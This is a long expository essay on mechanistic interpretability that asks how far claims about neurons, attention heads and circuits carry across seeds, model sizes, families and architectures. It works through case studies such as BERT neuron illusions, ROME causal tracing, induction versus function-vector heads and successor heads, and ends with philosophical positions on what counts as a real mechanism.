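Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that the usual similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even when the representations are no more alike. When they corrected for the scores expected by chance, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that such comparisons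 mix up two distinctions, nearby versus distant inputs and relations versus exact distances, and tests them separately.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that no one can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between representations to ignore. Suppose researchers compare two models on 500 sentences, each of which produces a list of 768 numbers, and count the models as equivalent if some linear map turns one model's lists into the other's. If no list from the first model is a weighted sum of the others, such a map always exists, even if the second model's lists are random. But if all distances between lists must match exactly, almost no two models will count as equivalent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that, without a stricter standard, researchers could mistake accidental correlations for shared representations.

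Even if representations do converge, this could be because the models learned from similar text and photographs, not because there is only one good way to represent the world. The distinction may not matter much for projecting a finding to next year's chatbot, which will probably learn from similar data too, but it matters for models trained on something very different, such as protein sequences. Researchers also couldn't work out which head copies names, or what ablating it would do, just from knowing that two models represent the same sentences as similar.

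### Which claims survive at which distance

The table summarises the evidence for each kind of claim as the target gets further from the source.

| Target | Structural claims | Functional claims | Interventional claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Layers vary, and only about 1–4% of neurons have a close match | Previous-token attention appears at about the same step in every Pythia run | Few direct tests |
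| Another size in the same family | Individual heads differ; a learned mapping predicts many important components in Llama-3 but very few in Qwen-2.5 | The main steps for indirect objects persist in Pythia from 160M to 2.8B | Ablating the heads for each main step has large effects throughout that range |
| Another family | Which tasks share components is similar in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M | Heads with familiar attention patterns recur, but their full function is less certain | Often fail, because models depend on different types of head |
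| Another architecture | Induction circuits are similar in Mamba, apart from a shift of one position | Most SAE features in a transformer and a Mamba model are similar | Little evidence |

Very few of these tests use models near the size of the most capable ones. Shao and colleagues note that most direct searches for circuits use models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Lieberum and colleagues are an exception because they studied Chinchilla 70B, but that model dates from 2022, and they didn't test whether a unit from another model recurred in it. The largest models in which Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits were one twenty-fifth the size of Chinchilla. Developers of the leading models mostly keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't run these experiments on those models. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers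 understand about them may widen as models grow. Nobody has shown that the regularities found in Pythia continue at the scale of the most capable models.

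## Working out what a failed test shows

Suppose that head H in GPT-2 small copies tokens in random strings, and researchers predict that its counterpart in a larger model will copy names in stories. The counterpart fails the test. The claim about H may have been too ambitious, but the prediction also relied on three other assumptions. The score has to measure copying, the matching method has to have found the right counterpart, and the larger model has to be able to complete the names in the first place. If U is the claim about the unit and M, C and T are these three assumptions, then

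(U ∧ M ∧ C ∧ T) ⇒ success

failure ⇒ ¬U ∨ ¬M ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬T

so a failure shows only that at least one of the four is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics in 1906, and Quine later extended it to science as a whole. Lin and Liu want researchers to list the assumptions behind their successes, and the same list is useful after a failure.

A failure still counts against the unit. Suppose researchers are 90% sure of each of the three assumptions, U and the three assumptions are all independent, and the test succeeds exactly when all four are true. If the researchers were 50% sure of U beforehand, a failure should lower their confidence to about 21%. If they were 90% sure, it should fall only to about 71%, and they would do better to check the assumptions before rejecting the unit.

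There are five main diagnoses, each with a further check that would support it.

| Diagnosis | What it would mean for H | Check that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No such unit | H's copying was an accident of the original prompts or the discovery method | Random heads do as well as H on the original test |
| A real unit with too broad a claim | Heads like H copy random strings but not names in stories | The narrower claim holds on fresh random strings in both models |
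| The wrong level of description | Copying is the work of a group of heads, and single heads vary | A claim about the group holds on fresh prompts in both models |
| A faulty measure | The counterpart copies names, but the score misses it, or the matching method picked the wrong head | Another measure or matching method gives a different result, and a case with a known answer shows which is right |
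| A target that does something else | The larger model can't complete the names, or does so in another way | It fails the task, or depends on other components to do it |

A test can fail for more than one reason at once. Researchers also have an incentive to avoid concluding that the proposed unit isn't genuine, and they can always blame the measure or narrow the claim instead. Either explanation is credible only if they check it in a way that could have proved them wrong.

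### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) wanted to know what individual neurons represent in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model, took the 768 numbers its last layer uses to summarise each sentence, and listed the ten sentences that activated a given neuron most.

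The top sentences for neuron 221 from the website Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, as in "On 15 September 1940", and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Any one of these lists would have looked like good evidence for a label for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets that most strongly activated a random direction, so finding a pattern doesn't distinguish a neuron from a random direction. Across the four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

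Top-activating examples mislead partly because each dataset covers only a small part of the language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset most sentences came from. If x is the activation for a sentence, v the direction and μ the average activation for the dataset, then

x · v = μ · v + (x − μ) · v

The first term is the same for every sentence in the dataset, so the top ten are the sentences that differ most from the dataset's average. They may not be extreme by any other standard. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time.

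This explains why the patterns change between datasets, but not why there are patterns at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest in any direction within a dataset are often close together and have a lot in common. Similarly, the northernmost villages in Norway are fishing villages and the northernmost in Italy are German-speaking, but "north" doesn't mean "fishing" or "German-speaking".

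The most unusual 1% of Quora questions, those furthest from the others, also filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them. The annotators' imagination contributed too, since one reported 40 patterns in 25 sets and another reported only 23 patterns in 40 sets.

The best-supported diagnosis for the claim that neuron 221 represents questions about songs is that there is no such unit, because random directions produced equally convincing patterns. BERT may still have general directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. They found such a trend in all four datasets for 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce this in fewer than one pair in a million.

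The diagnosis would change if, among fresh Quora questions, those about songs became steadily more common as neuron 221's activation rose across its whole range, and if this trend was clearer than for random directions. Neuron 221 would then be a real unit with a meaning within one kind of text, and the claim about it would have been too broad. An ablation that affected BERT's handling of questions about songs, and little else, would be even stronger evidence. Researchers who label sparse autoencoder features from the passages that activate them most strongly run the same risk, which they can reduce by reading passages from the whole range of activation and from several datasets.

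### Where a fact is and where to change it

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method called ROME, which replaces a single fact in a language model by changing the weights of one MLP layer. They chose the layer with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that works in three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of the right answer, which in this example is 0.923.
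2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the probability comes back.

The tracing effect is the share that returns:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

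If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5. On average, the effects were largest in early-to-middle layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, ROME should work best on the facts with the largest tracing effects in the layer it edits. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, which rules out the possibility that there was nothing to locate. They tried to replace each fact with a false one, and measured the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

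At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME normally edits, yet the edits worked. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

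Scores this high leave little variation for tracing to explain, so ROME alone would not be a very fair test. But Hase and colleagues also used three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task closely resembled tracing, with a noisy subject in the prompt and the true answer as the goal. The results were similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

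Hase and colleagues defend tracing by arguing that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing is meant to find where the model carries information about the fact as it processes a prompt, while editing requires finding where a change would best alter the answer. These places may differ. For example, a bank that stores a customer's name in a database can still change the name on a statement when printing it. Since each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may be able to override what other layers contribute.

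Later work supports this reply. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) studied attention heads that researchers had identified as the location of truthfulness. These heads looked special under a simple intervention. But after a search for the best possible edit, editing 16 random heads changed the model's answers about as well as editing the 16 identified heads.

The best-supported explanation for the failed prediction is therefore that the success of an edit is a poor measure of where a fact is located. If so, the failure does not refute the tracing results as claims about where information is carried. It does refute the claim that the layer with the largest tracing effect is the best one to edit.

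Comparing tracing with another method of locating facts could challenge this diagnosis. Hase and colleagues also located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell, and this did not predict the success of edits either. If the two methods placed most individual facts in different layers, it would be more likely that facts have no single location and that a layer is the wrong level of description. But if a more precise editing method succeeded more where the tracing effect was larger, that would suggest that the original prediction was right and ROME was too imprecise to confirm it.

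Despite this result, finding the right layers may sometimes help. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) fine-tuned models from five families to correct their failures as agents, and compared training throughout the network with training only in layers that an earlier analysis had identified. In a Qwen model, the restricted version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million, corrected the failures almost as well, and did less damage to behaviour that was already good. Results in the other families were mixed.

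### Induction heads and in-context learning

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it in large transformers. They measured it by how much better a model predicts text later in a passage:

token-loss difference = loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token

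In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot normally form induction heads, showed little improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, the improvement appeared in one-layer models too. In small models made only of attention layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning.

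The paper acknowledged that its evidence for large models was weaker. It included no ablations of the full-scale models, so the case rested on correlations, a few examples and the similarity between small and large models. The paper also suggested a rival explanation, that other kinds of head might form at the same time and account for more of the behavior in large models.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the claim in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. It took in-context learning to mean *few-shot* learning from examples in the prompt, as most researchers now do. For instance, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo". Other researchers had found *function-vector heads*, whose outputs seem to carry a summary of the task, so these heads might explain few-shot learning instead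 of induction heads.

To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is. They then replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task:

function-vector score = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it)

A high score means that this head's output alone can partly make up for the missing examples.

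The two types of head are mostly different. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, so an ablation of the best induction heads could also remove some heads that matter for another reason. Yin and Steinhardt designed their ablations to separate the two:

1. They ranked the heads by each score and ablated between 1% and 20% of them, replacing their outputs with averages.
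2. When they ablated induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In a model with 1,024 heads, that means sparing about 20.
3. They compared the results with ablations of random heads.
4. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt and 100 prompts per task. None of these tasks was among the 26 they had used to find the function-vector heads.

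| Heads ablated | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | In models above 1 billion parameters, about the same effect as ablating random heads | In models above 345 million parameters, a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads, though the gap narrows with size |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | A substantial drop, which exceeds the effect of ablating induction heads by more in larger models | A smaller effect than ablating induction heads |

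In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, so a researcher who studied only that model would not have seen the difference. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, confirmed that one measure can get worse with little change in the other. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text, but in one they ignored errors on any token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of all tokens. This model was 66% less accurate at repeating random strings, and its token-loss difference got worse during training. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers cannot normally be copied from the prompt, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the right answer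 never appeared among the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The token-loss difference therefore mostly measures copying, presumably because ordinary text contains so much repetition.

Some evidence favours the original claim. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that ablating a small share of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, and removed most of the benefit the models got from examples on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that perform both functions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it in either model.

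The answer may also depend on how developers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three models of up to 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew during training by duplicating existing layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning, but induction heads mattered more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. This fits Xu's finding that models of similar size can depend on different types of head.

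The evidence best supports the diagnosis that induction heads are a real unit but the claim about them was too broad. They exist in models of many sizes, and they help predict later text by copying from earlier text. The claim that they drive most in-context learning did not project, if in-context learning includes learning a new task from examples. The claim was too broad partly because it relied on a faulty measure, the token-loss difference, which gives so much weight to copying.

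Induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that learning induction first helps a model develop function-vector heads. But function-vector heads still developed in Şahin and colleagues' altered model, which had fewer and weaker induction heads, so a full set of strong induction heads does not seem to be necessary.

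The rest of a network can compensate for missing heads, as *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) notes, so a small effect from ablation does not prove that the heads normally do little. If researchers prevented this compensation and ablating induction heads then severely reduced few-shot accuracy in large models, the original claim would regain much of its support.

Another serious possibility is that the unit was described at the wrong level. Olsson and colleagues selected heads that copy exact tokens, but their hypothesis also covered looser matching, and one of their induction heads could match words across languages. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found separate heads that copy the meaning of whole words. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a passage that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Induction heads may also rely on other heads for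 more complex patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that induction heads attended to the right tokens less often when heads that match the wider context were removed.

A broader definition of induction might include all these heads. To support it, researchers would have to settle on the definition first, then use it to predict which heads matter for few-shot learning in models they have not studied. If those predictions were more accurate than predictions from function-vector scores, the original hypothesis would have been right about the mechanism and wrong only about which heads count as induction heads.

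## Deciding how far a unit must project to count as real

When a claim about a unit fails a test, a narrower claim often still holds. For instance, induction heads copy earlier text even if they don't drive most learning from examples. But researchers could keep narrowing a claim until it covers only the prompts they started with, so they need some idea of how far a unit must project before it counts as part of the network's own computation.

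For circuits, the problem arises from the start, because researchers usually find a circuit by choosing a task. Rai and colleagues point out that a task here is a human concept that nobody defines formally, and in practice it amounts to a dataset. Should a circuit found this way have to do anything outside its task to count as real?

### Mechanisms for a phenomenon

Many philosophers of science would say no. The *new mechanists*, who became influential in the 1990s and 2000s, hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the organised parts and activities responsible for it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, notes that their definitions of "mechanism" differ more in language than in content. In all of them, a mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon. Stuart Glennan wrote in 1996 that one cannot "even identify a mechanism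 without saying what it is that the mechanism does". Philosophers sometimes call this principle Glennan's Law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015).

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. A complete account of how it pumps blood can leave out much of what produces the sound. Similarly, an account of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects is complete if it covers everything that contributes to that behaviour. It doesn't need to explain what the same attention heads do when the network writes computer code.

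This view still requires some projection. *Rethinking mechanistic explanation* (Glennan, 2002) describes mechanisms as stable arrangements of parts that give the whole system stable dispositions, so the same mechanism should work on the next sentence of the same kind. Mechanists also distinguish how a system could produce a phenomenon from how it actually does. If a circuit can do the task alone but does it differently from the full network, it shows only how the task could be done.

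Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, criticises the idea that we can use mechanisms to settle objectively which clusters of properties are natural kinds. He argues that human conventions are "partly but ineliminably" involved in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

In Rai and colleagues' box-recall task, Qwen2.5-7B's circuits for neighbouring positions in the list of boxes shared 60–76% of their combined edges. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 41% for the first and eighth positions, and the circuits transferred less well in the same gradual way. Neither measure shows an obvious break at which to divide the circuits into separate mechanisms. Someone studying how the network recalls objects in general might call them one mechanism, while someone who needs to predict its answers about the eighth box might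 call them several.

Even if researchers choose a phenomenon by convention, they can be wrong about which heads contribute to it. They can also choose the phenomenon badly. The mechanists William Bechtel and Robert Richardson observed that scientists often revise how they define a phenomenon as they learn what produces it. If a network uses different mechanisms for two kinds of indirect-object sentence, researchers should split the task. They will discover the difference only by comparing kinds of prompt, so even a mechanist has a reason to look beyond the original dataset.

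### The case for requiring more

If a circuit only has to fit a dataset, too many circuits qualify. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets, and a search for the set that best fits a few hundred prompts may also fit patterns that occur in those prompts by chance. Testing on fresh prompts from the same source would reveal some of this overfitting, but not a badly chosen task, since a circuit found on a mixture of two tasks can be faithful to both.

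There is also little reason to expect a network's mechanisms to follow the boundaries of researchers' tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next token of ordinary web pages, not to perform the separate tasks researchers study, such as identifying indirect objects. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) adds that if a network used a different mechanism for each task, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the network itself.

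Kästner and Crook (2024) add a practical argument in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that explanations tailored to particular contexts are not enough for safety, because people need to anticipate what a system will do with new inputs. In their example, researchers stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, classified it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. It was explained by neurons that respond to both pictures and written words. Someone who had studied those neurons only on unlabelled photographs would have missed their response to words.

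These arguments are more convincing for the parts of a circuit than for the whole. Glennan himself required in 1996 that a mechanism's parts be real apart from their place in it, so that one could in principle remove a part and study it in another context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this requirement may be too strict for short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. The requirement suits attention heads, because researchers can easily observe the same head on another task. A head described as copying names should copy them elsewhere, though the indirect-object circuit as a whole would not have to do anything else.

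A network's structure might also settle some boundaries without reference to any task. Herbert Simon argued that evolved systems tend to be *nearly decomposable*, meaning they divide into parts whose elements interact more strongly with each other than with anything else. In his example, a watchmaker who builds stable sub-assemblies loses little work at each interruption, while one who doesn't has to start the whole watch again. This argument carries over only weakly to networks, because training adjusts all the weights together. Wang's community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small, found from the weights alone, suggests that networks still contain some such parts.

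### As far as the description goes

A middle view is that a unit must project across the whole scope of its description, and no further. A "circuit for indirect objects in sentences with two names" has to work on new sentences of that kind, while a "name-copying head" has to copy names in any text where a name needs to be copied. Researchers may choose either description, but the second requires many more tests.

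The weakness of the middle view is that researchers can narrow the description to fit whatever worked. "The heads that complete these 200 prompts" is as hard to refute as a description so abstract that every accurate network fits it. To prevent this, the description must also cover cases that researchers did not use to find the unit, and they must settle on it before they see the results for those cases.

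Descriptions can also be ambiguous about scope. "Name-copying head" might mean that the head copies names wherever names need copying (*coverage*), or that it copies names and does nothing else (*exclusivity*). A head can easily have coverage without exclusivity.

### One circuit, two tasks

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the indirect-object circuit does anything outside its task. They found that it recurs in GPT-2 medium, then compared it with the circuit for the Colored Objects task. In this task, the network might read that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and have to give the pencil's colour. They identified the important heads with *path patching*, a form of activation patching in which a change to one head reaches only the later components the researchers choose.

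Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two heads. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer to the output. The circuits differ in how they guide the mover heads. In the indirect-object task, three inhibition heads turn the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, three *content-gatherer heads* direct them towards the object in the question.

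GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours on the table, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help the model pick out the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a *negative mover head*, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

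The size of the improvement is not strong evidence, because the researchers used the right answers to decide where the heads should attend. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, simply by lowering the scores of wrong colours. Changing the inhibition heads alone gives better evidence. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the indirect-object circuit predicts. A claim about the effects of an intervention, first made for names, therefore projected to colours in sentences with quite different grammar.

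It is harder to say how common such reuse is. Merullo and colleagues chose the Colored Objects task because it seemed to call for a strategy similar to that of the indirect-object task. They found that only three of the 18 components in the circuit for completing a range of years were also in the indirect-object circuit. Reuse of particular heads also seemed to decline in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the indirect-object and Colored Objects tasks shared five in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL model's heads played the same role in both tasks.

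Two tasks may also share heads only because their answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse of heads between two tasks, but acknowledges that both required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might handle the answer rather than the reasoning. It concludes that researchers should assume neither reuse nor failure in a new setting.

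The middle view describes these results best. "Identifies indirect objects" is too narrow a description of the mover heads, while "copies one of several candidates from the text" covers what they do in both tasks. The inhibition heads are a less clear case. They can guide the mover heads in either task, but in the colour task they did so usefully only when researchers controlled where they attended.

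### Heads that count

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, started from a function that many tasks might share. They looked for attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" and "1" into "2". For each token t in eight kinds of sequence, they calculated the logits a head would produce if it attended only to t:

logits(t) = U × V × MLP₀(E(t))

E(t) is the token's embedding, MLP₀ is the network's first MLP, V is the matrix that determines what the head writes, and U converts the result into logits. A head passes the test for t if the item after t gets a higher logit than any other item in the same sequence. A *successor head* passes for more than half of the tokens.

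Such heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 large had none. In Pythia-1.4B, one head scored eight times as high as the next best. Gould and colleagues also collected 64 real passages in which the next token continued a numbered list. In all 64, removing this head's direct contribution lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head's.

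This is a wide range for a claim about single heads, but narrower than the name "successor head" suggests. About two thirds of the items on the test are the numerals from 1 to 200, so a head could qualify without incrementing any days or months. Roman numerals are a better test of coverage because they were not on the list. The successor heads in the larger Pythia models handled them well, but the one in the original Llama-7B did not.

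The claim that the heads increment tokens projected further than an explanation of how they do it. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found ten features that seem to represent a number's last digit, so that "2", "32" and "February" share one. A probe trained to read this digit from numerals was also right for 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences. The researchers then tried to change a token's place in its sequence by subtracting one feature and adding another. When they moved tokens to a later place, the head gave the right successor 89% of the time for the numbers 20 to 29, but only 53% of the time for months. Swapping features did not work at all for days and letters.

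The description is also not exclusive. On random passages of text, the Pythia head also completed acronyms, such as the start of "MTM" after "Microsoft Test Manager". Incrementing accounted for only 38% of the head's total contribution to better predictions. It can still be true that the head increments ordered tokens, but ablating it to stop a model from counting would also make the model worse at acronyms.

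### A memorised fact

Suppose a network has memorised where an obscure poet was born. A few components supply the name of the town whether the prompt is "She was born in", "Her birthplace is" or "The town where she was born is". They have no effect on prompts about any other subject, so a rule that real units must work in several tasks would exclude them.

That seems to be the wrong result. If ablating these components stops the network from naming the town, whatever the wording, and leaves its answers about other poets unchanged, they are part of how it produces the answer. The mechanists' most widely shared definition of a mechanism does not require regularity, partly to allow for mechanisms that work only once. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise counts memorised answers as part of how a model works, though they may reveal little about how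 it generalises.

On the middle view, the unit's scope is one fact in any wording. That scope is narrow, but there are many ways to ask where someone was born, so the claim could easily fail on wordings the researchers haven't tried. They should also check that random components don't have the same effect and that related facts are unchanged. Overwriting the fact would not be enough, because such edits often work in layers that have no special connection with it.

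A memorised fact may also depend on components with a much wider scope. Merullo and colleagues studied how GPT-2 medium completes prompts such as "The capital of France is" for 47 countries. Several MLPs build up information at the position of the country's name, and seven mover heads then copy the capital to the end of the prompt. Four of these heads also belong to the circuits for indirect objects and colours, but they are the only shared components out of 16. The circuit as a whole therefore projects to other countries, and its last step also projects to other tasks. Only whatever links France with Paris needs to have a narrow scope, and the study did not try to isolate that.

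Such a link can be real without being worth finding. A catalogue of a million memorised facts would be accurate, but it would barely help us predict how the network answers questions about anything else.

### Many decompositions, or just useful ones

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption behind the dispute so far, that a network has one true decomposition into units. They criticise Sharkey and colleagues' metaphor of carving networks at their joints because it implies that the joints exist regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules. An activity treated as simple at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below, and neither level is the correct one. On this view, a larger SAE can split a feature into several narrower ones without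 either dictionary being wrong.

Williams and colleagues call this position *explanatory pluralism*. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They expect different decompositions to suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs and detecting deception.

The best objection is that a network goes through one definite series of steps, and a convenient decomposition can still describe those steps incorrectly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the ideal description of these steps the model's *ur-explanation*, and argues that there is only one. It distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one that also predicts the activations at each layer. By the second standard, a proposed circuit that gives the right outputs but the wrong intermediate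 activations is an incorrect explanation.

Pluralists can accept this standard, and they probably need it to exclude convenient fictions. But it does not identify a single decomposition, since two sets of axes for the same plane predict the same activations. The standard also applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, so researchers have to decide how wide that distribution should be.

A *pragmatic* view goes further than pluralism and holds that usefulness is enough. If engineers can use a direction to monitor a chatbot or change its behaviour, they don't need to ask whether it is real. This view is attractive because it avoids a metaphysical argument that may never end, and many engineering decisions require nothing more.

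But a unit can be useful for reasons that don't last. A lie detector that only recognises role-play prompts will catch every lie as long as all the lies come from such prompts. Its users need to know when it will stop working, which depends on what it detects and how far that extends to new cases. A pragmatist can reply that a tool is useful only if it keeps working. This avoids the argument about the word "real", but finding out whether the tool keeps working takes the same tests on new cases that everyone else has to run.

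### What to write in the conclusion

The positions differ most visibly in what researchers should claim. Suppose a team has found GPT-2 medium's indirect-object circuit, confirmed it on new sentences with two names, and obtained Merullo and colleagues' results on colours. The table shows what the team might write under each position.

| Position | Conclusion of the paper |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms are relative to a task | "This circuit produces the model's answers on sentences with two names. We make no claim about what its heads do elsewhere." |
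| Units must extend beyond the task | "The heads that work on both names and colours are units of the model. The full circuit describes its behaviour on one dataset." |
| Units must project as far as their description | "The model has heads that copy one of several candidates from the text. We tested names and colours, and a failure on cities would count against this claim." |
| Pluralist | "To predict which name the model will choose, we divide the circuit into detecting, inhibiting and copying. Other divisions may suit other purposes, provided they agree about the effects of our interventions." |
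| Pragmatic | "Redirecting four heads corrects most errors about colours when we already know the answer. We have not shown that it helps when we don't." |

All five conclusions could be true at once. The third is the most useful to other researchers because it includes a prediction about a case the team hasn't tried. But a team that had tested only sentences with two names should write the first, because the third would be premature.
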